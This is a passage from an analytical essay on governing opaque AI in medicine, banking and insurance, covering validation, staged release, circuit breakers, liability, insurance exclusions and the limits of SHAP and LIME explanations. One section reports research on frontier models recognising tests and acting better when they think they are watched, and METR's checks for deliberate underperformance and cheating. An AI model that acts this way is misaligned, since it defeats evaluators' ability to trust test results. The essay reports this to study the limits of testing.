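Part of the difference depends on how late in a patient's stay predictions are still counted. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and co-authors tested the model at the same university and found an AUC of 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 with only those made before doctors ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, in which case a high score was accurate but gave them little new information.

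The case is awkward for computational reliabilism, because the model had two of the four kinds of evidence. The vendor had validated it, and hundreds of hospitals were using it. The case is also awkward for Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel's table, because validity depends on where a system is used and for what, and the model would have counted as valid on Epic's figures but not on Michigan's.

Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* gives two main reasons why opacity in medical AI matters. One concerns how doctors and machines make decisions together. The other is that opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model works outside the setting where it was developed. In this case, an explanation showing that the score depended on doctors' orders might have exposed the problem sooner, but the hospitals' mistake was to rely on the seller's tests. Outside testing exposed the problem without researchers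 needing to see inside the model.

Many authorised medical devices have even less public evidence behind them. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and co-authors reported in 2024 that 226 of the 521 FDA-authorised AI devices they examined, or 43%, had no published clinical validation. Only 22 of the 521 had been tested in a randomised trial. Manufacturers may have given the FDA unpublished evidence, but hospitals can't check it. Many devices reach the market because they are similar enough to an older device, and this route often requires no new clinical trial.

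In 2025, Branden Lee and co-authors examined recalls of 950 authorised AI medical devices. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls. The drug analogy is therefore more accurate as a description of how regulators could treat medical AI than of how they treat it now, because they would not approve a new medicine with as little evidence as many of these devices have.

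### Models that recognise a test

Testing relies on a system behaving the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, so no number of laboratory tests would have revealed how much the cars polluted on the road.

Frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, can do something similar without anyone programming it. In 2025, Joe Needham and co-authors asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Later that year, researchers from OpenAI and the testing firm Apollo Research found that recognising a test also changed how models behaved. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test of their alignment.

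If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the problem is worse than an ordinary gap between testing and real use, because more testing won't fix it. Three million trials without a failure would show only that the model rarely fails in tests it can detect.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already has to look beyond test scores. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. Such a check requires testers to ask why a model gave its answers, so validating these models depends partly on explanation, whether it comes from written reasoning or from evidence inside the model.

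Even when models perform as well as they can, testers struggle to measure their abilities. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR says in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind its original measure took people eight hours or less. The strongest models were soon completing nearly all of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

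METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, it would grow eightfold during a one-year clinical trial. The hospital would have good evidence about the model it tested, but few people would still be using that model.

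Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human completion times were off by as much as people's times typically differ. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

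A regulator would care more about how well such scores predict performance in a real job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough, because real tasks are messier than test tasks and companies may count success differently, but they are still much too large for a high score to validate a system for a particular job.

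Work that needs judgement is especially hard to score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models come closer to METR's standard than those of a year ago. But only experts can score such work, and they will never score three million examples.

### Releasing systems in stages

Supporters of validation reply that nobody has to prove a system safe in advance. A hospital can first run a model without showing doctors its predictions. If the predictions are accurate, a few doctors can use the model, then one ward, then the whole hospital. Staff keep recording the results and stop using the model if they get worse. London wants plans for this kind of continuing audit, and Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would make validation after release a legal duty, with human oversight as a fallback.

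Human oversight in the early stages also answers some of the ethical objections. The 2025 review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act on their own in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Staged release deals well with updates and new settings, because each hospital collects evidence about the version it uses on its own patients. It also reduces the problem of models that recognise a test, because the evidence comes from real use. A model could still behave well until it had more freedom or a better opportunity to misbehave, so good results at one stage are weaker evidence about the next stage if that stage gives the model more power.

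The rule of three estimates the risk at each stage. If a model handles 3,000 cases without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If the hospital then uses it for 30,000 patients, about 30 of them could suffer a failure before anyone knows the true rate. That may be acceptable if a failure means an unnecessary scan, but not if a single failure could cut off a city's electricity.

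Monitoring also requires someone to notice and count failures. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading crash descriptions one by one will become unsustainable as driverless fleets grow, and crashes are among the easiest failures to see. In lending, a bank can't see the failures that matter most to applicants unless it deliberately looks for them. It could approve a small random sample of the people its model would refuse and record how many repay. Some would default, and the bank would have to absorb those losses. A hospital can't do the same with pneumonia patients who have asthma, because sending some of them home at random would kill people.

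## The case for planning on lasting opacity

When people can neither explain a system nor test it thoroughly, the law can still limit where they use it and decide who pays when it fails. Supporters of this approach need only think that banks, hospitals and governments will start using opaque systems before research on explanation succeeds. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect the problem to last for language models, because the firms that use these models may never learn how the developers trained them.

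Some safeguards that seem to work without explanation need it at a later step. An automatic halt, for example, only helps if someone knows what should trigger it.

### Waivers for better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues made the fullest official proposal in their 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that supports financial supervisors. The views are their own, not the BIS's. They point out that, ironically, existing rules on model risk tend to demand the most explanation for models that are hardest to explain. Supervisors expect a bank to rate each model's risk and to check riskier models more often and more thoroughly. A model that nobody can explain will probably get a high rating if the bank uses it for something important.

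A strict supervisor would make the bank give up such a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this could cost banks and their customers real benefits, and suggest a waiver. A bank could use a complex model that falls short of the explainability standard if

- it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models
- its explainability gap, meaning how far it falls short, is limited
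- the bank adopts enough safeguards, given how risky the use is.

The safeguards include frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, some by outside firms. The bank would also monitor the model's outputs, control its data more tightly and have people oversee it. Circuit breakers would halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations. For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, supervisors could require the bank to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

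A supervisor will have to decide how large a lead counts as significantly better. TabPFN-3's lead over logistic regression on loan data might qualify, but LightGBM's tiny lead over the readable EBM surely would not. Most real cases will fall between these two.

The waiver is a smaller concession to opacity than it first appears, because the supervisor needs a fairly good explanation of a model to decide that the gap is small. A scoring model made of many decision trees might qualify if SHAP accounts for most of what it does, but a large language model probably wouldn't. If the SHAP account is false, the gap will look smaller than it is.

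Stability tests don't have this problem. The bank runs our loan applicant's file through the model several times, or changes her income by a few pounds, and checks that the score barely moves. This protects her from a model that would approve her one day and refuse her the next. But it can't protect her from a consistent mistake, like the one the pneumonia models made about asthma.

### A floor under a bank's capital

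Banks have to hold capital to absorb losses, and riskier loans require more of it. Some banks may estimate the risk with their own models, and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning for this. A bank benefits from a low estimate because it can then lend more with the same capital. If the model is opaque, the supervisor may not notice that the estimate is too low.

An output floor limits how far the model can reduce the requirement. Banks first weight their loans by risk, and in the simplest case

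capital = 8% × the higher of (model's risk-weighted loans) and (floor × standard risk-weighted loans)

where the standard figure comes from a crude formula that every bank can use. Suppose the standard formula gives a bank €1,000 million of risk-weighted loans, and its own model gives €500 million. Basel III, the current international rules on bank capital, sets the floor at 72.5%.

| Method | Risk-weighted loans | Capital |
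|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | €1,000 million | €80 million |
| Bank's model, no floor | €500 million | €40 million |
| Bank's model, 72.5% floor | €725 million | €58 million |
| Bank's model, 90% floor | €900 million | €72 million |

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for complex AI models than for traditional ones. The 90% figure is only an illustration. They also suggest allowing AI models only for some kinds of risk and some exposures.

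The floor protects depositors and taxpayers without requiring anyone to explain the model. However wrong the model is, it can't lower the bank's capital requirement by more than €22 million with the Basel floor, or €8 million with the stricter one. But the floor is only as good as the standard formula. If the loans lose €100 million, even the full €80 million required by the formula would not be enough. Once the floor applies, the bank can also swap safe loans for riskier ones with the same standard weight and hold no extra capital, because the model's risk estimates no longer affect the requirement.

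The same idea could work outside banking wherever a simple rule gives a tolerable answer. A hospital might let an AI system adjust a patient's insulin, but only within a range her doctor has set. An equivalent for a refused loan is harder to see.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker needs a number to watch and a limit at which the model stops. Suppose a bank's model normally approves 60% of the 1,000 applications it gets each week. Chance alone makes the weekly rate vary, with a standard deviation of

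√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

If the bank halts the model whenever the approval rate moves more than three standard deviations (about 4.6 points) from 60%, it will have a false alarm about once every seven years. If an update corrupts the income field and halves approvals, the bank will halt the model in the first week.

Now suppose that the model starts refusing everyone born abroad, who make up 3% of applicants. The overall approval rate falls only from 60% to 58.2%, which doesn't trip the breaker. A separate breaker for this group would catch the problem at once, because the bank would normally approve about 18 of the group's 30 applicants that week and the model approved none. But the bank would have to think of monitoring this group. It can use a circuit breaker without any explanation of how the model works, but with a good explanation it would know which breakers to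 install.

Stopping an AI system is also safe only if something else can take over. A bank can let loan applications wait a few days while officers work through them, but a city's electricity supply has to be balanced continuously, so its operator needs a simpler controller that is already running. Being ready to stop therefore costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. The bank, for example, has to keep people who can assess loans and give them enough practice to do it well.

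### What insurance supervisors recommend

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) covers similar ground for insurers, but more cautiously. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives supervisors guidance on applying existing principles. When insurers buy AI that they can't fully inspect, as they often do, IAIS wants them to examine the need for backup systems, mechanical controls on inputs and outputs, and "kill switches" that stop the system under conditions they set in advance. If a system can't handle a situation reliably, it should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

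IAIS also thinks AI may require more attention to outcomes and less reliance on checks beforehand. A neural network can combine a customer's address, job and shopping habits into a proxy for her ethnicity without its programmers noticing. Insurers can look for unequal results instead, but they need to know which group each customer belongs to. IAIS suggests collecting this information from customers where the law allows it, or estimating it from population data for each postcode.

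IAIS leans toward the opposite view from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues on high risks. It suggests that insurers consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools are weak. It also considers meaningful explanations particularly important when a customer disputes a high-risk decision, and holds insurers responsible for explaining such decisions whatever tools they use. An insurer could run an opaque claims model with guardrails for years and still have to explain it as soon as a customer challenged a refusal.

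### Keeping opaque systems out of some roles

The law can also keep AI out of a role or confine it to a supporting one. The EU AI Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. IAIS suggests that insurers could restrict complex AI to challenging and fine-tuning traditional models. Role limits are the best protection against irreversible harm because the system is never put in a position to cause it. To set one, a regulator has to understand the role, including what a mistake would do and whether anyone could correct it, but doesn't need to understand the model.

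However, a system meant to support a decision can end up determining it, as SCHUFA's scores did when lenders drew strongly on them. A welfare office could check for this by counting how often its staff depart from the system's advice. If they follow it in 998 of 1,000 cases, the advice may be excellent, or the staff may have stopped judging cases for themselves. To find out which, the office could have staff decide some cases without seeing the advice, then compare their decisions with it.

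A supporting role can also create a new need for explanation. Suppose an insurer's simple formula sets a premium at €600 and the complex model suggests €900. If nobody can explain the higher figure, the underwriter can only ignore it or defer to it. An underwriter who defers is letting the complex model set the price.

### Appeals that start from the facts

Letting people appeal to a human who decides afresh protects them from mistakes in their own cases, without anyone having to explain the first decision. The IAIS wants insurers' customers to be able to correct data about them, including data from third parties, and to ask for human intervention.

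Such appeals work best where the right answer doesn't depend on the model. The law defines who qualifies for a housing benefit, so an official can apply the rules to the applicant's rent and income. But no legal rule determines whether our credit applicant will repay, so an officer reviewing her refusal can rely only on experience or the score. If the officer relies on the score, the applicant has had no real appeal. The evidence on whether reviewers actually depart from a machine's advice comes later.

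The workload from appeals may be manageable. If a lender refuses 400 people a week, a tenth of them appeal and each review takes two hours, the reviews take 80 hours a week, or about two full-time officers. But an appeal corrects only one decision. The model will repeat the mistake on later applicants unless the lender records the decisions it reverses and looks for a pattern.

### Logs and incident reports

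If a hiring system rejects someone in spring and she complains in autumn, the supplier may have replaced the model by then. According to Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, companies that connect to an AI service often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped the result. It can then be impossible to tell which setup produced the decision. IAIS recommends that insurers keep detailed event logs that supervisors and auditors can see and, for high-risk uses, a store of every model they have deployed.

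With a complete log and the stored model, an expert can investigate why the system rejected her by rerunning her application and changing one item at a time. The log alone doesn't show the reason, but without the log and the model, no explanation method could be applied. Any law that relies on explanation therefore needs logging rules first.

Incident reports help prevent the same failure from harming more people. If one hospital reports that its AI scan reader misses tumours on images from a new scanner, others can check for the same fault. But someone still has to decide what to do about a failure that nobody understands. After Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, the 737 MAX kept flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. Regulators could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash without fully understanding the cause, but they needed to know what to fix before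 letting it fly again.

### Approval before use

Under an approval rule, a developer may not release a system until a regulator agrees that it is safe enough. This suits harms too large to put right afterwards. It also puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, since the system stays off the market while the evidence is unclear. But if the regulator relies on tests, its decision is subject to their limits, because tests can miss rare failures and some models can detect that they are being tested. Looking inside the model is part of the remedy for those limits.

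In late 2026, members of the US Congress proposed three major bills on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Distinctive feature | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | Introduced |
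| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version, without its original Republican co-lead |

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, though Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that an earlier draft from Senate negotiators would have done so.

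Supporters of approval disagree about who should do the testing. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom favours a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier blueprint, argues that government testers could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier labs. It also warns that an approval rule is effective only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. An agency that falls behind has to delay safe models or approve some that it hasn't properly examined.

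These bills would do little for our loan applicant because they concern the most capable general models, which don't include her bank's scoring model.

### Liability when nobody can show what went wrong

A person injured by a product normally has to prove that it was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. If the product is an opaque AI system, she may be unable to prove the defect or its effect, because nobody can show her what the system did. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, leaves the burden of proof with her but lightens it. It treats software as a product, and the manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless.

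Under Article 10(4), a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence:

1. The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the point, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.
2. She shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The recitals in the Council of the EU (2024) text give machine learning as an example of complex technology. They also say that a claimant doesn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics, or how those characteristics make her case harder to prove.

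Suppose an AI system misses a tumour on a woman's scan and she loses a year of treatment. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant material, such as test results and logs, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the manufacturer complies, her expert may find that the system misses far more tumours on scans from her hospital's new machine than on others. This could show that a defect is likely, and the network's complexity could satisfy the other condition for presuming one. The manufacturer would then have to rebut the presumption, even though nobody on her side had explained why the network misread her scan.

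Her claim would be much weaker if her only evidence were her own missed tumour. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and even good radiologists miss some tumours. So the directive replaces explanation with evidence about results, which she can use only if someone has collected it.

The directive also requires the court to presume a defect in her favor if the manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. The recitals include cases where a product lacks legally required logging. This protection is weaker for now because the EU postponed the AI Act's logging duty along with other high-risk rules.

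Explanation can matter again at the end of the case, in the manufacturer's defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. It might argue that no known method could find a flaw among billions of parameters, in which case opacity would help it. The woman could reply that ordinary testing on the new scanner would have found the flaw. Member states may remove this defence for specific types of product.

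The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that people don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover a refused loan or benefit. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove claims based on an AI user's or provider's fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write them into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). No court has yet decided how much evidence makes a defect in an AI system "likely", and most of the directive's value to claimants depends on the answer.

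### How insurers have responded

A right to compensation is worth little if the firm can't pay, and firms usually rely on insurance to cover such payments. Insurers can sometimes price a risk without understanding it. A car insurer can charge young drivers more because they crash more often, whatever the reason. This works because the insurer has decades of claims data and because one driver's crash doesn't cause thousands of others on the same day.

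Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs €100,000. If the failures are independent, their insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or €10 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the remaining one. The average is still €10 million a year, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

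Some insurers began offering cover for AI in 2025. At Lloyd's of London, a policy developed with the startup Armilla could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell well below the level Armilla had measured at the start. Such a policy depends on a performance test rather than an explanation. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that other insurers, including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. One underwriter told the newspaper that the outputs of AI models were "too much of a black box".

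Exclusions have since spread through general liability and professional policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), which warns that most policyholders haven't checked for them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in the United States, and no replacement coverage from the insurers that states license and regulate most closely. Many other policies don't mention AI. A think-tank report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) warns that this silence could lead to disputes over who pays.

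New companies are trying to fill the gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, which has raised $10 million to monitor its customers' AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. The insurance specialist Erin Kenneally thinks insurers are still excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it. She told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, that her new company aims to give insurers the evidence to price AI. That gives her a commercial interest in the shortage of cover.

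Lawmakers could make insurance compulsory for high-stakes AI, as many countries do for cars. A hospital could then use an AI system to read scans only if an insurer would cover it, and patients harmed by it could count on compensation. But if insurers refuse to cover opaque systems, explanation would become a condition of use, and underwriters would decide how much was enough.

### Whether safeguards make firms careless

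Critics of this approach worry that having safeguards can make companies less careful. A bank with a waiver and a circuit breaker, for example, may examine its model less closely than a bank that has to explain it. The risk is greatest when companies are allowed to use opaque models before the safeguards are in place. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who warned that postponing the high-risk rules would encourage companies to sell their riskier systems before the rules apply. Because the US guidance on model risk is unenforceable, a bank could skip both the explanation and the safeguards meant to replace it.

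Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' proposal is less open to this criticism, because a bank gets the waiver only in return for the safeguards. A supervisor could also test the safeguards. For example, if the bank claims it can stop using its model at short notice, the supervisor can pick a day and ask it to stop.

### Harm that money can't undo

No payment can give back the years that Dutch children spent in foster care after the tax authorities wrongly accused their parents. Liability is meant mainly to make firms careful beforehand, as its supporters say, but firms often stand to lose less than the harm they cause. If only one injured patient in five wins compensation, the firm pays about a fifth of the cost. A startup with €5 million can't lose more than that, however much harm its product causes.

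Circuit breakers can also act too late, since most react to failures that have already happened. Protection against irreversible harm has to come from approval rules and limits on roles, backed by liability. These measures also do the most harm when the system would have been safe. A hospital that waits two years for permission to use a good scan reader will miss tumours in the meantime.

### Whether anyone would still try to explain

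If the law stops requiring explanations, developers may stop working on them, though liability preserves some of the incentive. A manufacturer that can show why its scan reader missed a tumour, and that the cause was not a defect, has a good way to rebut the presumption. Engineers also need to find the cause of a failure to fix it.

But liability can also discourage investigation. If an internal report traced the missed tumours to a fault in the network, a claimant could ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose it. A cautious manufacturer might therefore prefer not to commission such a report.

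A supervisor could deal with this by making waivers temporary, though Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't propose this. A bank might get a two-year waiver, and to renew it, the bank would have to apply the best current explanation methods to its model and hand over the results. If the methods had improved enough, the supervisor could end the waiver and require the explanation.

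## Whether after-the-fact explanations are true to the model

If a supervisor tells a bank to apply the best current explanation methods to its model, the bank will probably supply SHAP values, LIME weights or counterfactuals. These can mislead people even when the bank calculates them correctly, because each method addresses a narrower question than the one most people have in mind.

### How the methods get their answers

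SHAP starts from the average score and divides up the difference between that average and the applicant's own score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the formula from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose the bank knows only some of the applicant's inputs, a set S. Let v(S) be the average score when the bank fixes those inputs at her values and fills in the rest from other people's files. The SHAP value of input j is

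φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in the average score when the bank learns input j. The first is the share of all possible orders in which the bank learns exactly the inputs in S before j.

For example, suppose a model gives a risk score of 1 to people who have both high debts and missed payments, and 0 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have high debts, half have missed payments, and the two are independent, so the average score is 0.25. Our applicant has both and scores 1. If the bank learns about her debts first, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If it learns about them second, the average rises from 0.5 to 1. The SHAP value of her debts is therefore

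φ = ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.375

Her missed payments get the same value, and 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1. But paying off her debts would lower her score by 1, not 0.375. The SHAP value is correct, but it describes how she differs from the average applicant and doesn't predict what would happen if she changed something.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a model's score among its inputs that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. Calculating the values exactly for d inputs means evaluating 2ᵈ sets of inputs, over a million when d is 20, so software usually estimates them from a sample.

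LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ weight(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + complexity of g

where f is the bank's model and each z is an altered copy of her file. The weights, and so the result, depend on which copies count as close to the original. If risk falls steeply as income rises to £32,000 and then stays flat, income will look very important within £1,000 of her £30,000 salary and much less important within £20,000 of it.

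A counterfactual search looks for the change v to her file x that has the smallest size ‖v‖ and satisfies

decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

Someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change, for instance whether a £5,000 raise is bigger than one fewer missed payment. Most software also searches by trial and error, so the change it finds works but may not be the smallest one that would.

### Two models with the same explanation

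Suppose a model's only input is income, which is low, middle or high with equal probability. This time the score is the chance of approval, so a higher score is better for the applicant.

| Income | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Models A and B both have an average score of 0.5. A middle-income applicant scores 0.5 under both, so her SHAP value for income is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in each case. A raise would lift her score to 0.8 under model A and cut it to 0.2 under model B, but she can't tell from the explanation which model the bank uses.

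She might also take the zero to mean that income doesn't matter. Medical researchers have drawn similar conclusions from Shapley values, the general form of SHAP values. In a study of cancer trials cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), researchers treated values near zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

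She can learn a little from the zero. It means the average score is 0.5, so the scores for low and high incomes must add up to 1. If she found out that low-income applicants score 0.2, she could work out that high-income applicants score 0.8.

### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this idea into a test. It has four steps:

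1. List every model that the bank might be using, given what the applicant knows. This could be all decision trees, for example.
2. Keep the models that would give her the score she received.
3. From those, keep the models that would also give her the explanation she received.
4. Draw a random sample S of other people, and compare the scores that the two remaining groups of models could give them.

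If F_predict is the group left after step 2 and F_explain is the group left after step 3, the explanation is informative when

Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

An explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which it rules out at least one pattern of scores. A person who receives an uninformative explanation of her score learns nothing certain from it about how the model scores anyone else, beyond what she already knew from the score itself.

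The zero in the three-income example passes this test, although it doesn't tell her whether a raise would help. The test is therefore a weak one, and Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They prove that popular methods fail even this test when the bank's model could be arbitrarily complex.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
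|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how fast the score changes at her exact inputs) | All differentiable functions | Smooth functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor (an if-then rule that usually gives her result) | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
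| Counterfactual that works but may not be the closest | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Closest possible counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions |

The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that, apart from the overall average, a person's SHAP values depend only on the model's scores for people who match her exactly on at least one input, such as an income of £30,000.00. If the inputs are continuous, nobody else in a random sample will match her exactly. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each person in the sample and give each of them any score, while leaving her SHAP values unchanged. A tree ten levels deep has at most 1,024 boxes, so it can't give everyone in a large enough sample a separate box, and her SHAP values then limit the scores it can give other people.

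A counterfactual has a similar weakness. If the bank's model is jagged, it might approve her at an income of £45,000 but refuse her at £45,100. The closest possible counterfactual is more useful because any smaller change would still end in refusal, but ordinary search software can't guarantee that it has found the closest one.

Günther and colleagues show that for SHAP, gradients and ordinary counterfactuals, any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for the same complex models. Better software doesn't help, because the proofs already assume that explanations are calculated exactly.

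The theorem covers only tabular data, so it doesn't settle anything about images or language models. The negative results for SHAP also assume continuous inputs. Many credit models use inputs with only a few possible values, such as the number of missed payments, and Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid. Even for these models, SHAP can be uninformative if some combinations of inputs never occur, because it also uses the model's scores for those combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

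The third limit is that the theorem concerns what the applicant can rule out with certainty. She might still guess correctly most of the time, because banks don't choose their models to make guessing as hard as possible. Günther and colleagues leave this question to future work, but Bilodeau and colleagues have some evidence on it.

### How often people would guess wrong

Bilodeau and colleagues studied two practical questions. One was whether raising an input would raise the score, which matters for recourse. The other was whether the model reacts to an input at all, which matters if the input is something like a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. Their theorem covers methods whose values add up to the difference from the average and that treat the parts of an additive model separately. SHAP is one of these methods. For rich classes of models, such as neural networks, any rule for answering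 these questions from the values alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule has at least an 80% chance of flagging any model that reacts to the watermark, it also has at least an 80% chance of flagging some models that ignore the watermark. Someone who flagged 80% of models at random, without using the explanation, would do just as well.

This is again a worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of very simple formulas with one input, the explanation had the wrong sign in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. People can't tell in advance which method will work on a model unless they already know a lot about that model.

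These results make the first table in this section more worrying because they come from ordinary networks, not ones built to be difficult. But they concern small changes to one input at a time, and the networks in the tables were small. Results for a real bank's models could be better or worse.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that methods that give each input its own share fail even for some extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It proposes giving shares to groups of inputs instead. For our applicant, the bank could report her high debts and missed payments as one joint reason.

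Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. In one of their examples, an examiner wants to know whether a model reacts to any of ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would find more than 90% of such reactions and raise no false alarms. A supervisor with access to the model could do this easily, but a refused applicant can't run the model at all. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

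### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

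Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. The results varied widely:

- For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.
- For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position.
- For images, LIME and SHAP agreed well when they ranked large regions, with a correlation of 0.90. Two methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001, which is almost no agreement.

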